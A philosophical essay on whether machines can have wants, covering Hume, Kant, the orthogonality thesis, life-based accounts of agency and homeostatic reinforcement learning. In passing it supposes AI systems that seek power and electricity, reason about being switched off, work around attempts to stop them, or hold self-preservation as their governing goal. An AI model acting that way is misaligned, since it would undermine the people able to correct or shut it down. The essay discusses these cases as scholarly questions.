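3. Tracing causes moves people only if they care about the effects. If you dread toothache, learning that sugar causes it may put you off sweets. If you were indifferent to toothache, and to everything that follows from it, the same discovery would leave you exactly as you were.
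4. So reason alone cannot start an action. It cannot hold one back either, because only an opposing impulse could do that, and reason has no impulses to supply.
5. Nor can a passion contradict reason. A belief represents the world and may get it wrong, whereas anger is simply a condition that someone is in. A passion is unreasonable only when it rests on a mistake, such as fear of something that does not exist, or a choice of means that won't work.

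Hume accepted that, on his view, someone who would rather see the world destroyed than suffer a scratched finger is not making an error of reason. He also had to explain why people so often feel that reason has overruled a desire, as when a drinker refuses another glass for their health. According to Wright (2012), in *Motivation*, Hume answered that people mistake calm passions for reason. A settled concern for one's health is barely felt, so when it outweighs the desire for a drink, the decision seems to come from reason.

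The contrast in step 5 is an early version of what philosophers now call direction of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe, writing in 1957, described a man who goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. If the basket doesn't match the shopping list, the man should change what is in the basket, but if it doesn't match the detective's record, the detective should change the record. A desire is like the shopping list, and a belief is like the record. Michael Smith later described the difference by what happens when you find that the world doesn't match your belief or desire. If you believe there is milk in the fridge, you will normally stop believing it when you look and see none. If you want there to be milk in the fridge, you will still want it after you look, and you may go to the shop.

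The detective cannot work out what to buy from his record, however good it is. Tekülve and Schöner (2024) used the two directions of fit to organise an artificial agent, giving it six types of mental state taken from the philosopher John Searle. They built in desire as one of the six from the start, rather than relying on beliefs to produce it.

Thoughts can still bring about desires. A skater who learns that the ice is thin wants to get off it, and Hume himself said that the prospect of pain produces aversion. *Hume and the Debate on 'Motivating Reasons'* (2009) warns against assuming that Hume held the standard "Humean" view, on which belief alone cannot motivate. But the skater's fear depends on minding drowning as well as on learning about the ice. A discovery's effect on a machine will likewise depend on how the machine is disposed to respond to discoveries, and no amount of further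 discovery determines that disposition.

### Kant's reply

Immanuel Kant thought reason could move the will without a desire. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he described a man whose ruler threatens to execute him unless he gives false evidence against an honest person. The man may not know whether he would refuse, but he will admit that he could. Kant took this to show that recognising a duty can move someone to act even against their love of life.

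A follower of Hume will say that the man has a calm desire to be honest, or to be able to live with himself. The trouble is that whatever anyone does, someone can credit them with a desire to do it. Thomas Nagel made this point in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), where he accepted that everyone who acts on purpose has a desire but denied that the desire always comes first. If you know that you will need Italian next year, you may see a reason to start lessons now, and the wish to start may result from seeing that reason.

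Christine Korsgaard found a gap in Hume's argument in 1986. Hume begins by limiting reason to comparing ideas and tracing causes. If that is all reason does, then of course it can't supply ends. Kant thought that reason also tests principles of action, for example by asking whether everyone could act on the same principle, and a person who accepts the result as a reason would then have a motive. Hume needs an argument that no such reasoning exists, and steps 1 to 4 don't include one.

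Korsgaard is right that Hume's argument depends largely on his premise, but Kant's view gives only limited support to the idea that machines could acquire wills by thinking, because it applies to beings that already ask what they should do and care about the answer. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins does not ask what it should do. Even if reason can motivate an agent that deliberates, improving a program's predictions would not make it such an agent.

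### Whether a machine could reason its way to a want

Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, applied Hume's argument to computers in *Machine wanting* (2013). He argues that wants, preferences and cares are physical things or events, whereas a chain of logic can only end in another proposition, so a machine that ran on pure logic would never want anything. His web essay *Teleology* gives the example of a purely logical being that meets a charging bear. The being correctly deduces that the bear will knock it down and eat it, but it doesn't move, because nothing in these facts implies that being eaten matters.

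This is hard to fault as an account of what logic can prove, but it is less clear what it excludes, because no actual computer runs on pure logic in McShea's sense. In 1895 Lewis Carroll pointed out that even an ordinary inference requires more than propositions. His tortoise accepts the premises and accepts that the conclusion follows, but still declines to draw it, and adding this step as a further premise does not help. Something has to make the reasoner move from premises to conclusion, and in a computer the circuits do it. Engineers can also build a machine that moves from "this plan scores highest" to carrying out the plan. That may or may not amount to wanting, but McShea's argument about logic doesn't rule out such a machine, because the move from score to action is a physical event, not an inference.

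McShea thinks that machines might want things if they have the right structure. In his theory, every goal-directed system consists of a small thing moving within a larger "field" that directs it. A homing torpedo moves within the sound spreading from a ship, and a migrating cell in an embryo moves within a chemical gradient. Because the field is present wherever the small thing wanders, the field can bring it back from almost any position. This explains persistence and plasticity without any influence from the future. *Field goals* (2022) adds the example of a self-driving car that satellite signals guide to a waypoint.

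The small thing also needs some freedom. McShea compares it to an atom in a helium balloon that someone moves three centimetres to the left. The atom keeps bouncing around and may move right for a while, but on average it shifts three centimetres left with the balloon. The comparison only illustrates how something large can direct something small without fixing every movement, and McShea doesn't think the atom has a goal. He suggests that a want is a field inside the brain. Someone who wants to post a letter may stop to pick up the newspaper, take a phone call and drive round some roadworks, but still end up at the post office because the want persists while thoughts and movements come and go.

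The theory fits the torpedo and *E. coli* fairly well, since sound and sugar surround them. Applying it to wants is a guess, as McShea acknowledges. He points out that moods and desires change more slowly than thoughts and that people can't easily switch them off. That is true, but many slow things in the brain are not wants. *Agency as Internal Control*, which McShea wrote with Gunnar Babcock, argues that the torpedo is directed by a field outside it, while an agent directs itself through fields inside it. The more of these internal fields there are, and the more deeply they are nested, the greater its agency.

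By this account, a machine would need a lasting internal state that keeps faster processes on course. *Machine wanting* allows that the containment of those processes could be virtual, so an ordinary computer might simulate behaviour driven by wants. McShea suspects, however, that physical containment works better and may require new hardware.

Jebari and Lundborg (2020) argue in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* that an agent can acquire new beliefs by itself, through learning, but that a new desire must derive from one it already has or come from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. They add that a general agent needs "productive" desires, which can direct behaviour in many contexts, and that no agent can derive these from unproductive ones. For example, a chess player can derive a desire to control the centre of the board from a desire to win, but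 cannot derive an interest in the electricity supply from it. They conclude that AlphaZero could not become a general agent by improving itself, although people could build a general agent on purpose.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro has imagined a chess computer that is told to maximise its performance, works out that more computing power and a reliable electricity supply would help, and sets out to get them. Its goal concerns its own performance in the physical world, and it has enough information about that world to work out what affects that performance. AlphaZero's objective concerns only positions on a board. Jebari and Lundborg seem to be right about AlphaZero, but a system whose task already refers to the wider world starts with something much closer to a productive desire.

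Jebari and Lundborg's other claim, that desires never arise from learning alone, still allows a machine to come out of training with a desire that nobody intended, because training is an outside influence. A program that rewrites itself could also change its own goal through a copying error. The new goal would not derive from the old one, and it would be a stretch to call the error an outside influence. Jebari and Lundborg do cast doubt on the idea that a machine could start to care about things merely because it had become clever enough.

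### Whether intelligence brings curiosity

Bhushan's argument depends on a very similar idea. In The Wire he calls curiosity "perhaps one attribute" of the human mind that comes from pure intelligence and not from emotion. He argues that a curious superintelligence would want to understand the human body, the planet and the universe. For that it would need a stable society, so it would favour compassionate people over aggressive ones, and this could be the source of its morality.

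If McShea's logical being discovered that it did not know what lies beyond the observable universe, it would have learned a fact about its own ignorance. That fact would not imply that the being should care, just as the facts about the bear did not. Curiosity is the desire to find out, so a curious machine already wants something.

Jebari and Lundborg ask where such a desire comes from. An earlier desire could explain some of it, since knowledge helps with almost any project and a machine with a project would have reason to seek it. But this kind of curiosity ends when the knowledge stops being useful, and a machine built to schedule trains has little use for facts about the far side of the universe. Bhushan's superintelligence wants understanding for its own sake, so its curiosity would have to come from outside.

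In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues gave game-playing agents an extra reward whenever the consequences of an action differed from what the agent had predicted, and the agents explored even when the game gave them no points. This is evidence that a machine can have something like curiosity, but not that intelligence produces it, since the researchers had to add the reward.

Hume treated curiosity, or the love of truth, as a passion, and he ended the *Treatise*'s long discussion of the passions with a section on it. His later *Dissertation on the Passions* may seem to support Bhushan, because it says that abstract relations of ideas are "the object of curiosity, not of volition", which could suggest that curiosity belongs to reason. But in the *Treatise* he compared philosophy to hunting, since people enjoy the effort and difficulty of both, but only if the quarry seems worth catching. He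 also noted that some people long to know their neighbours' affairs even when these do not concern them, which sounds more like appetite than logic.

Bhushan could reply that questioning is part of intelligence, and he comes close to saying so. An intelligent machine would then be curious by definition, but being good at answering questions would not be enough to show that a machine is intelligent in this sense. AlphaFold, for example, answers very hard questions without asking any. The argument would still need evidence that getting better at answering questions leads a system to start asking them, and Bhushan gives none.

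His moral conclusions do not follow from curiosity anyway. Scientists have often learned how something works by breaking it, and a superintelligence curious about human society might learn more from a crisis than from a stable democracy.

### Intelligence and final goals

If intelligence does not bring curiosity with it, perhaps it doesn't bring any particular goal. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom proposed that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. Orthogonal means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a point can have any value on one axis whatever its value on the other. A superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

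Bostrom qualified the thesis by noting that a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and that a mind that urgently wished to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. By intelligence he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pains except those on Tuesdays, and who would therefore choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom accepted that it might be, but said the man could still be a superb planner.

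The thesis fits well with Hume's theory but does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong supports a narrower version of the thesis by describing agents that would satisfy it. One is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that weighs every computable account of its surroundings and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but its method of choosing stays the same whatever the reward is for.

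Bostrom's claim is about what is possible, so it does not imply that strange goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people who worry about AI sometimes infer likelihood from possibility. Bostrom's claim also does not imply that an intelligent system must have a final goal at all. It is compatible with Bhushan's curious superintelligence, a bored one, or a machine that answers questions and wants nothing.

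Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for AI as a threat to human survival uses "intelligence" in two senses. That case combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. The claim about control seems to require *general* intelligence, like ours but greater, and humans can think about their goals and revise them. If the two premises use "intelligence" differently, the conclusion does not follow.

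Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds clever ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A chess program that never looks beyond the board is like the soldier, and is harmless. To become dangerous, it would have to notice that the world contains electricity, rivals and an off switch. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can notice all this would be unable to notice that some things matter more than winning. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but cannot think that it would be wrong to kill people, and they find that limit arbitrary.

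The best reply is that the machine could think both thoughts and still have no reason to change. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, distinguishes ability from motive. A superintelligence whose only final goal is to make paperclips might write excellent papers on ethics and know that people consider its goal worthless, but it will care about this only if caring leads to more paperclips. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines the machine wondering whether to protect ecosystems instead. It needs a standard to compare the two goals, and the standard it has is the number of paperclips. Switching is nearly always a bad idea by that standard.

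Häggström describes exceptions in which a machine has reason to replace its final goal. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offer to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agrees. Even then, the change serves the old goal. Looking beyond the chessboard and replacing one's final goal are therefore different abilities in practice, because the existing goal gives a reason for the first and usually a reason against the second. This answers the charge that the distinction is arbitrary. The argument for risk can use instrumental intelligence in both premises, however broad that intelligence is.

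This reply could still fail if three conditions that Häggström lists all hold: there are objective moral facts, a sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and anyone who knows them is moved to act on them. The combination is not outlandish. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the existence of moral facts, and about 41% towards internalism, the view that moral judgement necessarily motivates.

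But Dung argues that internalism offers less protection than it seems to. A professor of ethics might give impeccable advice and be completely unmoved by it. Strict internalists can accept that such a person exists, but they deny that the professor's statements about right and wrong are sincere moral judgements. They would have to say the same of a superintelligence that announced that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, so internalism would not rule out such a machine.

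The reply is weaker where it assumes that the machine has one definite final goal and judges everything by it. Häggström admits some circularity here, since on his account a goal that someone revises after reflection was never their final goal. People seem to be different, because they have many conflicting aims, and thinking about the conflicts sometimes changes what they care about. Dung suggests treating only basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, as human final goals, since reasoning can't remove the need to breathe, but this leaves out most of what people live for. A machine with a similar mix of aims might also revise them on reflection. This limits Häggström's argument, but it isn't a reason to expect the machine to become good, because where it ended up would depend on the aims it began with.

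Dung thinks a better objection would show that a machine cannot learn certain abilities without also acquiring certain goals. Peter Railton made a similar suggestion in 2020, partly because psychopaths, who respond poorly to moral considerations, also have other cognitive deficits. If learning to understand the world and learning to respond to other people's interests depend on each other, most superintelligent systems might acquire some morality as they learn, even if a paperclip maximiser remained possible. Against this, Dung points to reinforcement learning, where large and sophisticated systems become excellent at maximising something as trivial as a game score. He leaves open whether such a narrow reward could also train the wide range of real-world abilities a superintelligence would need.

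## Whether only living things can want

Some biologists and philosophers think only living things can want anything. In their view, other philosophers are mistaken to stipulate that the paperclip maximiser has a final goal, and a machine that turned the whole planet into paperclips would still not want paperclips. If this view is right, the argument from evolution fails at its second step, because the process that produced wants works only in living matter.

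### How a cell makes itself

The case starts from what a cell has to do to go on existing. In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-making. An autopoietic system continually produces the parts it consists of, and those parts keep the production going. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes how this works in a free-living cell:

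1. Metabolism turns nutrients into large molecules, including proteins and the fatty molecules that form membranes.
2. The proteins fold into working shapes, and proteins and fats assemble into larger structures. They do this properly only in the tightly regulated fluid inside the cell.
3. The membrane keeps the fluid in that condition by letting nutrients in and waste out.

The first two stages produce the membrane, and the enzymes that run metabolism are folded proteins, so each stage depends on the others. Unlike a car factory, which makes cars, a cell makes its own machinery.

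A candle flame does something similar to a lesser degree. Its heat melts the wax that feeds it, and a draught can put it out. But the flame doesn't make the wick, whereas a cell uses energy to build the structures that direct its energy, and each of those structures helps produce at least one of the others.

Not everyone defines life this way. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (Shirt-Ediss, 2016) describes two camps among researchers on the origin of life. The larger camp defines living systems as those that reproduce and evolve. The smaller one, which includes Shirt-Ediss, focuses on how an individual cell maintains itself in the present. The argument that only living things can want depends on the second view, because the first would exclude a mule, which can't reproduce but presumably wants to eat.

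### Jonas on why organisms have concerns

In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a link between self-maintenance and wanting. Unlike a stone, an organism must keep replacing its matter or it will fall apart. It does not depend on any particular atoms, but it always needs new ones, and Jonas called this condition "needful freedom".

Ezequiel Di Paolo explains in his review, *“The Phenomenon of Life”, by Hans Jonas*, that on this account metabolism alone gives an organism concerns. It divides the surroundings into things that help the organism continue, things that threaten it and things that make no difference. Sugar is good for a bacterium whether or not a biologist judges it to be. Animals can also store energy and move, which puts a distance between a need and its satisfaction. A fox, for example, has to cross a field to reach a hare. Jonas thought that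 desire and fear belong in this gap.

A sceptic could say that the fox and the bacterium are just complicated arrangements of particles, and that "concern" is a convenient label. Jonas replied that we know better because we are organisms and have inside knowledge of needing things. A mind without a body might reasonably have doubts. Our inside knowledge is good evidence that people have concerns, weaker evidence that bacteria do, and no evidence that machines don't.

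### From stakes to wants

Put together, these ideas give an argument against machine volition:

1. To want something, a being must have something at stake, so that some outcomes are better or worse *for it*.
2. Nothing is at stake for a being unless it has to keep making itself and can fail.
3. Computers do not make themselves. People manufacture, power and repair them.
4. So nothing is at stake for a computer, and any goal it pursues is really someone else's.

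The third premise is true of every computer now in use. The first must mean that only a being with a life to lose can want anything at all, including things that shorten its life. It can't mean that every want aims at survival, because people want to win at chess and male *Antechinus* mate themselves to death.

That claim is less obvious, and Jonas left part of it unfinished. Di Paolo asks whether sex and care for offspring get their value from metabolism, or whether a new form of life can introduce values that go beyond staying alive. He points out that the answer matters for machines. If some animal values do not come from metabolism, a system without a metabolism might have values too.

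The second premise carries most of the weight, and most of the disagreement is about it.

### Jaeger's three differences

Johannes Jaeger, at the University of Vienna, has given one of the fullest recent versions of the argument. He finds three differences between organisms and algorithms.

The first is autopoiesis. An organism's primary goal is to keep itself alive, and nobody gave it that goal. An algorithm's goals come from a programmer, even when they arrive indirectly through training data. Jaeger accepts that algorithms can have purposes and can choose between tasks without supervision, but says they always do so on someone's behalf.

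Jaeger calls the second difference embodiment. Engineers keep software and hardware as separate as they can, so that one machine can run many programs. A cell has no such separation. Its genes specify the enzymes that read its genes, and those enzymes work only after folding in conditions that the whole cell maintains. Jaeger argues that putting a program into a robot does not remove this difference, because someone else has to supply the sensors and motors. The program would have to produce its own hardware.

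Finally, organisms live in what Jaeger calls a large world, where information is scarce or misleading and most problems are badly defined. An algorithm operates in a small world of code and formatted data, where every problem is well defined. An organism must work out what is relevant to it, and Jaeger argues that no algorithm can do this in general, since nothing is relevant to an algorithm in the first place. He concludes that "an algorithm cannot want or need anything, because it is not alive".

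The last difference is the weakest. Jaeger's example of an organism that handles relevance is a bacterium, which has evolved mechanisms for telling nutrients from toxins. But *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals it can't digest. Natural selection gave it a short list of things to respond to and no way of questioning the list, which looks a lot like a small world.

Jaeger also says that an algorithm does not need to use energy to persist, since people can store, erase and reload it without affecting its performance. This distinguishes algorithms from dogs more than from bacteria, which laboratories routinely freeze for years and then revive.

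Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, reach a similar conclusion from the history of biology. They distinguish organisms by three features: an organism's life is precarious, because it has to find food and avoid being eaten; it synthesises its own chemical components; and it is the product of a long line of reproduction. They conclude that machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency of their own, and that any agency machines seem to have reflects the people who made them. Their main addition to Jaeger is the emphasis on ancestry, which is hard to defend as a condition for wanting, because a creature's ancestry affects what it wants only through the body and brain it ends up with.

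### Jaeger's forecast and his claim about goals

Jaeger also listed seven marks of general intelligence and predicted that algorithms could manage only reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning. They would remain unable to use common sense, handle ambiguity, find new ways of representing a problem or set their own goals. He called superintelligence "an unrealistic myth" and thought language models would remain narrow tools.

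As a forecast about ability, Jaeger's claim has held up poorly. Language-model agents now take loosely worded requests, work out what the user probably meant and carry on through many steps that nobody specified. They write software and help with research that no one had first reduced to a well-defined search. They often make mistakes, but Jaeger claimed that the whole approach ruled such abilities out.

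This does not affect Jaeger's claim about goals. An agent that interprets a vague request brilliantly is still working on the user's request. Jaeger's definition of general intelligence also requires setting one's own goals, so a machine could match people at every task and still not meet it. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues has no such requirement, so the two sides could agree about a machine's abilities and disagree about whether it was an AGI.

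The progress does weaken one step in Jaeger's argument. He held that true general intelligence requires agency, and that agency requires self-production. Machines have acquired much of the ability that general intelligence involves without self-production. So either they have agency after all, or much of that ability doesn't require it.

### Hill's search for a volition

In *Whence Machine Volition?*, Robin Hill asks computer scientists who expect machines to want things to point to the part of the computer where the wanting would be. Her argument does not involve metabolism.

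She uses the simplest general model of a computer, which Alan Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, each of which can hold a symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. The head is always in one of a fixed number of states. A table of transitions lists what to do for each combination of state and symbol, such as writing a new symbol, moving along the tape or changing state. With enough tape, the machine can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can.

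Hill defines a volition as whatever yields a goal, and then looks for one:

- It could be data on the tape. Programmers can certainly write down a formula meaning "agent A wants P", but then they have put the goal there themselves.
- It could be one of the states or transitions. Then something must explain why that state or transition is in the machine, and the question starts again.
- A random change to a symbol could produce a new goal, but volition is deliberate and an accident is not.
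- Perhaps it emerges from the machine as a whole. Hill rejects this because she thinks that observers project emergent properties onto a system from outside.
- That leaves the process of running the program. But a Turing machine is a definition of some actions and does not perform them, so a running process is not a Turing machine.

She ends with a question rather than a proof, asking what it is about wanting that eludes computation.

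Hill gives the last item on the list too little attention. A Turing machine described on paper doesn't add numbers either, but that doesn't mean computers can't add. If volition happens while a program runs, Hill has shown only that we won't find it in the program's specification.

Her search also combines the question of where a want is with the question of where it came from. The second question raises a problem for any creature, because if a goal is genuine only when an earlier volition produced it, that volition needs an explanation too, and so on back. In rats, the chain ends in natural selection, which has no volition.

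### The same tests applied to organisms

Someone who searched a rat's brain in Hill's way would find cells that fire when their voltage passes a threshold, connections of various strengths, and some noise, none of which is a desire for food pellets. The connections came from genes and experience, so pointing to them only raises the question of how they got there. Yet the devaluation experiments are good evidence that the rat does want things, which suggests that wanting can be a property of the whole system.

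Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, make a related reply to the claim that only living things have motives of their own. A bacterium does whatever its internal state and the forces of nature determine, so in their view it follows rules just as a program does. Anyone who denies that programs have their own motives because they follow rules must therefore deny it of simple organisms too.

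Botelho and colleagues also wrote a program that starts with no notion of goals, observes its own behaviour and works out which goals would make sense of it. It can then explain each action by what the action contributed. But a system can describe itself as having a goal even if that goal has no influence on what it does. They acknowledge this, and they do not claim that the program feels anything.

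Hill could answer that people know from their own case that brains can want. That is true, and it is Jonas's inside knowledge again. But it shows that searching for a want among the parts is a poor test, because the search would find none in a brain, the one case where we already know the answer.

Evolution raises a similar problem for the idea that a machine's goals belong to someone else. Bacteria did not choose survival as a goal. They act in ways that keep them alive because lineages that acted otherwise died out, and Jaeger agrees that natural selection often produces goal-directed behaviour. In that sense, organisms also got their goals from outside.

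A defender will say that evolution is not a person and has no purposes, so the bacterium's goal can't be evolution's goal in the way that a chess program's goal is its programmer's. The distinction is fair, but to test how much it matters, suppose chemists assembled a bacterium from scratch, identical to a natural one down to the last molecule. Nobody can do this yet, and *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) notes that even a fully autonomous cell remains beyond synthetic biology. The chemists would have purposes of their own, such as publishing a paper. But the artificial bacterium would need sugar just as its natural twin does, and it would be strange to say that only one of them had anything at stake.

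A designed thing can have stakes of its own. Jaeger can hardly object to this, since he predicts that AGI, if anyone ever creates it, will come out of a biological laboratory. That leaves only the argument's second premise, that a thing must make itself in order to have stakes.

### Giving a machine needs

One way to test this premise is to build needs into a machine and see what is still missing. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, supplied the mathematics, though their aim was to explain animals. Physiologists had long described homeostasis, the process by which bodies keep variables such as temperature and blood sugar near a set point. Reinforcement learning described how animals learn to get rewards but didn't explain why some things are rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin derived the reward from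 the state of the body.

Here the drive, D, is the distance between the internal state and its set point. The reward for an outcome is D before the outcome minus D after it.

Suppose an agent has one internal variable, energy, with a set point of 10. If its energy is 6, its distance from the set point, D, is 4. A meal that adds 3 units raises energy to 9 and lowers D to 1, so the reward is 4 − 1 = 3. A second identical meal raises energy to 12 and D to 2, so the reward is 1 − 2 = −1. Whether the meal is rewarding or punishing depends on how much energy the agent already has, and nobody assigned the meal a score.

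In this simple version, a meal is worth 3 to an agent whether its energy is 6 or 4. Real animals value food more when they are hungrier. Keramati and Gutkin capture this by making drive grow faster than the distance. If D is the square of the distance, the meal is worth 16 − 1 = 15 at energy 6, and 36 − 9 = 27 at energy 4.

They also proved that an agent that maximises these rewards will keep its body as close to the set point as it can, as long as it cares somewhat less about later rewards than about earlier ones. Suppose each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Adding up all the rewards and rearranging the terms gives:

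total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change its starting drive, D₀, so it can increase the total only by making the later drives smaller. Without the discount, all the drives between the first and the last would cancel out, so an agent that starved for a week and then ate would score as well as one that ate every day.

Such agents can also act before a need arises. In one simulation, a signal came an hour before a dose of alcohol that would lower the agent's temperature. The agent learned to start warming itself at the signal, as real animals do in the same situation.

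So a machine can learn to value things according to its needs, but these may not be needs in Jonas's sense. In a simulation, "energy" is a number, and reaching zero affects the program only if a programmer has arranged for it to. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) makes the same point about thermostats, which regulate temperature but have nothing at stake. By that standard, a system has something at stake only if the processes it regulates are part of what makes it exist.

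### Giving a machine something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, then neuroscientists at the University of Southern California, proposed putting the regulation into a body that could come to harm. Researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and Man and Damasio asked "whose goals?" They wanted a robot to have self-preservation as a goal that governs its other goals.

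The robot would need a vulnerable body. A metal robot has no reason to worry about paper cuts, as Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* puts it, but one made of soft material full of sensors could detect a cut in its skin and start to repair it. Man and Damasio expected the robot to learn its own ways of staying intact, so that its basic values would be "organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed". This is only partly right, because the engineers would have decided that the robot should value its survival, even if it discovered for itself that it values shade.

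A body is not enough if its condition doesn't affect what the machine does. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) allows that a low battery or a damaged sensor could give a machine something to lose, but only if engineers make such conditions part of the system that controls its behaviour. Telling a chatbot that its battery is running out only describes the condition in text, so it gives the chatbot nothing to lose, even if the reply sounds anxious.

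*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, 2025) defines vulnerability and mortality for reinforcement learning. An agent is vulnerable if events can damage its sensors, its means of acting or the policy that selects its actions, and so make it less likely to survive. It is mortal if it can enter a state from which it can never act again. Agents in most reinforcement learning are not mortal in this sense, because a character that falls off a cliff, for example, reappears at the start with everything it has learned.

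Their paper argues that mortal agents would try to keep their options open, since a dead agent has none, and that this could lead them to look after others whose help they need. The second claim is still a hope, because the paper sets out a framework and reports no experiments. The paper's definitions matter more to the dispute about life, because they let an engineer specify what it means for a machine to be "at risk", at least if no backups of the machine are kept.

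Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, want to copy much more of biology. They call organisms "natural born autonomous" because organisms have to act and learn on their own behalf from the beginning. Their other four design principles are that living things assemble themselves from active parts, continually rebuild themselves, exploit the physics of their bodies, and coordinate their parts through constant signalling.

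Active parts, meaning parts with goals of their own, are perhaps the biggest departure from normal engineering. Computer designers make components so dependable that programmers can ignore them. Cells have their own goals, and cancer can result when the body fails to keep them working together. Pezzulo and Levin remark that robots don't get cancer, because their parts have very little autonomy, but that this could change.

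They don't rule out machines in principle, but they think autonomy has to be there while a system learns and can't easily be added afterwards. Their examples show how flexible living things are. Tadpoles with an eye on the tail instead of the head can still learn from what they see. This is evidence that biology's method works, but it doesn't show that no other method could.

### What a defender of the life requirement can answer

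A defender can point to the set point of 10 in the energy example. An engineer typed it in and could change it to 3 tomorrow, and the agent would then keep its energy low just as reliably. Nobody can do this to a cell, because chemistry determines what keeps it going. According to *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), outsiders assign a robot its values, while an organism has values because its own existence depends on a vulnerable metabolism. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) summarises the work of the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, who holds that drive and need express the life of the whole organism. If so, a computed D is at most a model of a need.

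This argument is strong against simulated agents but weaker against a soft robot whose controller stops permanently when its skin fails, because physics then determines what keeps the robot going. A defender of the argument then has to say that the robot only protects itself and, unlike an organism, does not make itself.

But self-making comes in degrees. People can't synthesise nine of the amino acids they need and have to get them from food. A robot that fitted its own spare parts, made elsewhere, would make less of itself than a person does, and one that made the parts from raw materials would make more of itself than the first robot. It is hard to see why wanting should begin at a particular point on this scale.

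According to *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), people who link autonomy to life disagree about whether it requires metabolism. The strict view says it does, while a softer view accepts artificial kinds of self-maintenance. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a close connection between consciousness and life, but in a passage quoted in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026), he concedes that robots with bodies could have real, non-biological homeostasis, though not autopoiesis, and that they would then be "artificially alive". On the softer view, engineers could try to build machines that meet the life requirement.

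### Fact or definition

Some of the dispute is about facts. Engineers may or may not manage to build a machine that produces its own parts. Pezzulo and Levin may be wrong that autonomy has to be there from the start. Experiments could show whether a machine without a metabolism can pass the devaluation test that the rats passed.

Suppose a machine passed this test, pursued an aim that none of its makers had intended, and worked around attempts to stop it, but ran on ordinary chips and made none of its own parts. Jaeger would say that it wants nothing, while someone who defines wants by what they do would say that it wants to achieve its aim. No further observation of its behaviour would settle the matter, so the disagreement is about what "want" means. López-Díaz and Gershenson suggest dividing such words into more specific concepts, and distinguish self-regeneration, goal-directedness, the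 ability to act on what is likely to happen, and the ability to change what counts as staying viable. They also treat purpose that comes from within as one consideration among several, and doubt that it could separate every organism from every possible machine.

The choice of definition still matters for ethics, because people may owe the machine some consideration if it really has something to lose. Otherwise, they can switch it off without guilt.

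Whether only living things can want matters much less for forecasting. Jaeger infers from his account of agency that a misaligned AGI running free is extremely unlikely. This does not follow, because a machine can get out of control without wanting anything, as a lorry with a faulty handbrake can roll down a hill.

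## How training can give a machine goals

A trained program may work around obstacles to reach a particular outcome, even though nobody wrote an instruction telling it to. A lorry rolling downhill with a faulty handbrake won't steer round a tree to reach the bottom. Whether or not the program's behaviour deserves the word "want", researchers understand well how simple programs that learn by reinforcement acquire it.

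### How value passes back to earlier actions

When an image classifier labels a picture during training, an algorithm compares the label with the correct one and adjusts the classifier slightly. The label doesn't affect which picture comes next. A program trained by reinforcement learning isn't told the correct move. It receives only a score, which may come long after the move that earned it, and every move affects the situation the program faces next.

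Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, deals with the delay by keeping an estimate, Q(s,a), of how much reward will eventually follow from taking action a in situation s. After each action it updates the estimate:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[R + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

R is the reward just received, and max Q(s′,a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, s′. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones, and α sets how far each update moves the estimate. The part in square brackets is the error, which is what the action now seems to be worth minus the previous estimate.

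The program therefore corrects one estimate with another instead of waiting for the final result. Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, borrows the example of a weather forecaster who says on Monday that there is a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, then lowers the estimate to 60% on Tuesday. By Tuesday, there is already reason to suspect that Monday's forecast was too high.

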